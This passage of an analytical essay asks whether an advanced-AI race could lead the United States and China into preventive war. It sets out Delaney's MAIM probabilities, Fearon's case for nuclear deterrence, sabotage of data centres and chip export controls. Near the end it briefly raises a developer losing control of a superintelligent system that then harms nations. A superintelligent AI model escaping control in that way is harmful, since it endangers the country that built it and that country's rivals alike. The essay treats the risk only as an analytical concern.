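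Efforts to build resilience could prompt an earlier attack. Ehud Barak wanted to attack Iran's plants before they were out of reach. If the United States began to disperse and protect its data centres, a rival that feared American dominance might likewise conclude that it had to attack soon. The danger is smaller if, as Mazarr expects, AI progresses gradually and unevenly, so that no state could gain complete dominance all at once.

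### Delaney's estimate

Delaney is more pessimistic in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* He thinks that if only one country developed superintelligence, it would be more likely than not to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no one could stop it from getting its way. Other countries could not punish it for breaking a treaty, so they would have little reason to trust one, which is an extreme form of the commitment problem. A reader who had studied the same question put the chance of such an advantage below 10 per cent in a reply.

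In a later essay, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney breaks the MAIM argument into three steps and estimates how likely each is. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that Chinese attacks, including hacking and sabotage, would delay American AI by at least six months. If that happened, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. He multiplies these to get about 25 per cent for the whole sequence. The other rows below follow from his figures.

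| Outcome | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose nearly all its power | 1 − 0.7 | 30% |
| China expects this but does not cause a six-month delay | 0.7 × 0.4 | 28% |
| China causes the delay and the United States backs down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 25% |
| China causes the delay and the United States does not back down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 17% |

None of these figures is the probability of war. The last row describes the most dangerous scenario, but it includes cases in which the United States protects its data centres and carries on. The estimates are also one researcher's guesses, and the last figure depends heavily on the first. If the chance that China expects to lose its power were 30 per cent, the last figure would fall to about 7 per cent.

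### Would nuclear weapons still deter?

James Fearon, whose 1995 theory Delaney applies, doubts that AGI would bring such dominance. In his chapter of the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that AGI will not end nuclear deterrence. To end it, AGI would have to let a state destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons in one attack or block nearly all of them in flight.

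A disarming attack would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and bombers at about the same time. It would depend on thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could test together, and the target could add decoys or move its weapons unpredictably. A missile shield would face similar problems, and a rival could look for other ways to deliver its bombs. Fearon points out that North Korea has 7 per cent of the American population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion. If wealth and conventional strength cannot overcome such a small arsenal, an AI-driven economic boom would not let either the United States or China conquer the other.

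If Fearon is right, nuclear weapons reduce the risk of a preventive attack by limiting what a rival could gain from having AGI first and by making an attack on that rival extremely dangerous. He acknowledges that AGI could help a state seize territory its opponent doesn't consider vital, and that fear of a first strike could be dangerous in a crisis.

Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the collection, replies in effect that leaders act on their beliefs about AGI, whether or not they are true. The invasion of Iraq in 2003 is the clearest precedent, because the weapons programme that American leaders feared did not exist. A government convinced that AGI would soon make its nuclear weapons useless might feel it had to act while those weapons still worked. Beliefs can also favour peace, and Mueller notes that Chinese leaders may be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, expecting to copy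 the technology and put it to better use.

In a RAND exercise described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), participants advised the American government on its response to the development of an AGI. Those who thought AGI would give the first country to develop it a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response. This is a small piece of evidence, since an exercise carries none of the risks of a real decision and an aggressive response need not mean an attack. But it suggests that warnings about the power of AI could increase the danger of conflict, a dilemma that Import AI also raises.

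In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suspect that many policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make preventive war less likely. They think this could change if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Leaders might then accept a risk of nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis.

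### Could the leading state reassure its rivals?

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could persuade its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. An ordinary promise is credible because breaking it would hurt the country that made it, for example by damaging its reputation. That harm may look trivial to a state about to become far stronger than everyone else. The leaders who make the promise may also come to want more as their power grows, or they may leave office and their successors may break it. For example, a new American president abandoned the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran.

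Patell and Guest suggest combining measures, including public pledges, AI models instructed to respect other countries' sovereignty, and internal controls on how officials use the most powerful systems. They doubt these measures would reassure a rival that was certain of being at America's mercy. But a rival may be unsure whether AI can bring a decisive advantage, whether the United States will get it, and whether the United States would then use it to threaten the rival's survival.

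A calculation with invented numbers shows why this uncertainty matters. Suppose the rival puts the three chances at 50, 50 and 80 per cent, so it sees a 20 per cent chance of disaster. If war would do it 15 per cent as much harm as that disaster, it does better to attack, provided the attack is sure to work. If American restraint lowers the last chance from 80 to 50 per cent, the risk of disaster falls to 12.5 per cent and the rival does better to wait, so partial reassurance can be enough. If the attack had only an even chance of working, the rival would attack only if it saw a risk of at least 30 per cent, so it would hold back even without reassurance.

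### How AI compares with the earlier cases

The table gives a rough comparison, with the United States and China in mind.

| Condition | An earlier case | Advanced AI in late 2026 | Effect on the risk of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the shift | Feared Iraqi bomb, 2003 | Possibly much larger, but disputed | Raises it if leaders expect dominance |
| Speed of the shift | Russia's railway, 1904 | Fast, with no clear finish | Uncertain |
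| Visibility of progress | Syria's reactor, 2007 | Data centres visible, capabilities mostly hidden | Raises the risk of error |
| Could one strike stop it? | Yes, in Syria | Almost certainly not | Lowers it |
| Reconstitution | Iran after 2025 | Software easy to copy, chips slow to replace | Lowers it |
| Nuclear retaliation | Soviet threats to China, 1969 | Both sides have nuclear weapons | Lowers it greatly |
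| Alternatives to attack | British rearmament after 1936 | Catching up, copying or stealing models | Lowers it while they seem workable |

Forecasters now expect the shift much sooner than they used to. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. They add that many people now expect AGI within a decade, and that a few think it has already arrived. Mueller, writing in 2025, did not expect it before the 2030s. An earlier shift would give rivals less time to find allies, negotiate or adapt, but also less time to plan an attack.

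Russia's railway and Egypt's Soviet-bloc weapons took time to change the military balance. Fearon expects similar delays between developing a powerful AI model and gaining military power from it, because people still have to build factories, make the weapons and reorganise armed forces around them. Such a delay could reassure a rival that it had time to respond, but it could also give the rival a last chance to attack, as Egypt's delay did for Israel.

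Delaney notes that satellites can help outsiders estimate a data centre's capacity but can't show what software it runs. The problem gets worse when developers keep their best models to themselves. Spies can provide some of the missing information, but American analysts misjudged China's bomb programme in 1964, even though its plants were much harder to hide than a computer file.

Israel could stop Syria's programme by destroying one building, but the United States and China have many data centres, many experts and the money to rebuild. They could also copy a trained model to another site before or during an attack. Iran's missing uranium posed a similar problem, but a state cannot copy uranium. Chips are harder to replace than software, so an attack could reduce, for months or years, how much AI a country could run, but the country would still have the knowledge to build it.

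None of the preventive attacks discussed earlier hit a country that already had nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union may have considered attacking China in 1969, when China's arsenal was tiny, but it did not. An open attack by the United States or China on the other's homeland would therefore break sharply with that record. Covert sabotage is easier to imagine, because the attacker can deny it and the victim may be unsure what went wrong. But the victim might retaliate against the wrong country or respond more strongly than the attacker expected.

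A state that is behind in AI may also expect to catch up, as British leaders expected to catch up with Germany in the 1930s. China can learn from published research, copy American products or steal models. Delaney thinks Russia may have a stronger motive than China to sabotage American AI, because it has less hope of competing.

### Chip controls as pressure short of force

The United States already tries to slow Chinese AI without force by restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China. Hendrycks and colleagues think access to these chips may come to define a country's power, because AI agents running on them could do the work of a skilled workforce.

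China already has less computing power than the United States. Delaney notes that this could keep China from competing even if it had the same AI models.

Like the oil embargo of 1941, the chip controls restrict something a rival needs to keep up. But Japan burned its oil and had almost no other supply, while China can keep using the chips it has and makes more of its own. Some Chinese AI models already run on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. The controls therefore do not give China a deadline like Japan's.

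Taiwan is the main reason for caution, because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims the island. Japan went to war partly to seize another source of oil, but China might not gain working chip factories by invading Taiwan, because they depend on foreign equipment. Rendall and colleagues still expect an AI race to make a crisis over the island more likely to end in war.

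By slowing China, chip controls probably give American leaders less reason to consider an attack. But they probably also weaken one of Chinese leaders' best reasons for waiting, the belief that they can catch up. If the controls became much tighter just as Chinese leaders came to expect AGI to bring lasting dominance, China's position would more closely resemble Japan's in 1941.

### Where the comparison fails

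Private companies develop the most advanced American AI, whereas governments controlled most of the fleets, railways and weapons programmes that frightened rivals in the past. China could mistake a company's commercial decision for American policy. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military writers treated AlphaGo, a Go-playing program by Google DeepMind, as a sign of American state power. Chinese leaders might instead doubt that Washington could control AGI built by a private company, which would reduce their fear of it. That doubt would also make American promises about what such companies will do less convincing.

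AI also has far more civilian uses than a bomb or a battleship. This makes an attack harder to justify, because it would harm hospitals, businesses and other ordinary users. It also makes an agreement harder to check. In their chapter of the RAND collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that military and civilian AI are often so similar that inspectors would have to look into both military and economic secrets. Miles Brundage, another contributor, suggests tracking computing power instead. A chip can perform only so many calculations per second, so inspectors could ask a country to account for how it used most of its advanced chips.

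If a developer lost control of a superintelligent system, that system could harm the country that built it as well as its rivals. A state might therefore want to stop a rival's reckless project even if it trusted the other government completely. This motive differs from the fear of relative decline, and a promise not to abuse AI would not remove it. But the two governments would then share a reason to slow down. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds in a series of game models that such shared risks could create conditions for cooperation. Delaney likewise expects that if China were worried enough to sabotage American AI, it would probably agree to limit its own AI in exchange for an American slowdown.

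AI might also make promises easier to believe. Delaney suggests that better lie detection could show whether leaders intend to keep a treaty, and that developers could build an AI that refuses to help its own country overpower others. No rising state in the earlier cases had anything comparable. But a rival would still need a way to check that the developer had not secretly built a second AI without that safeguard.
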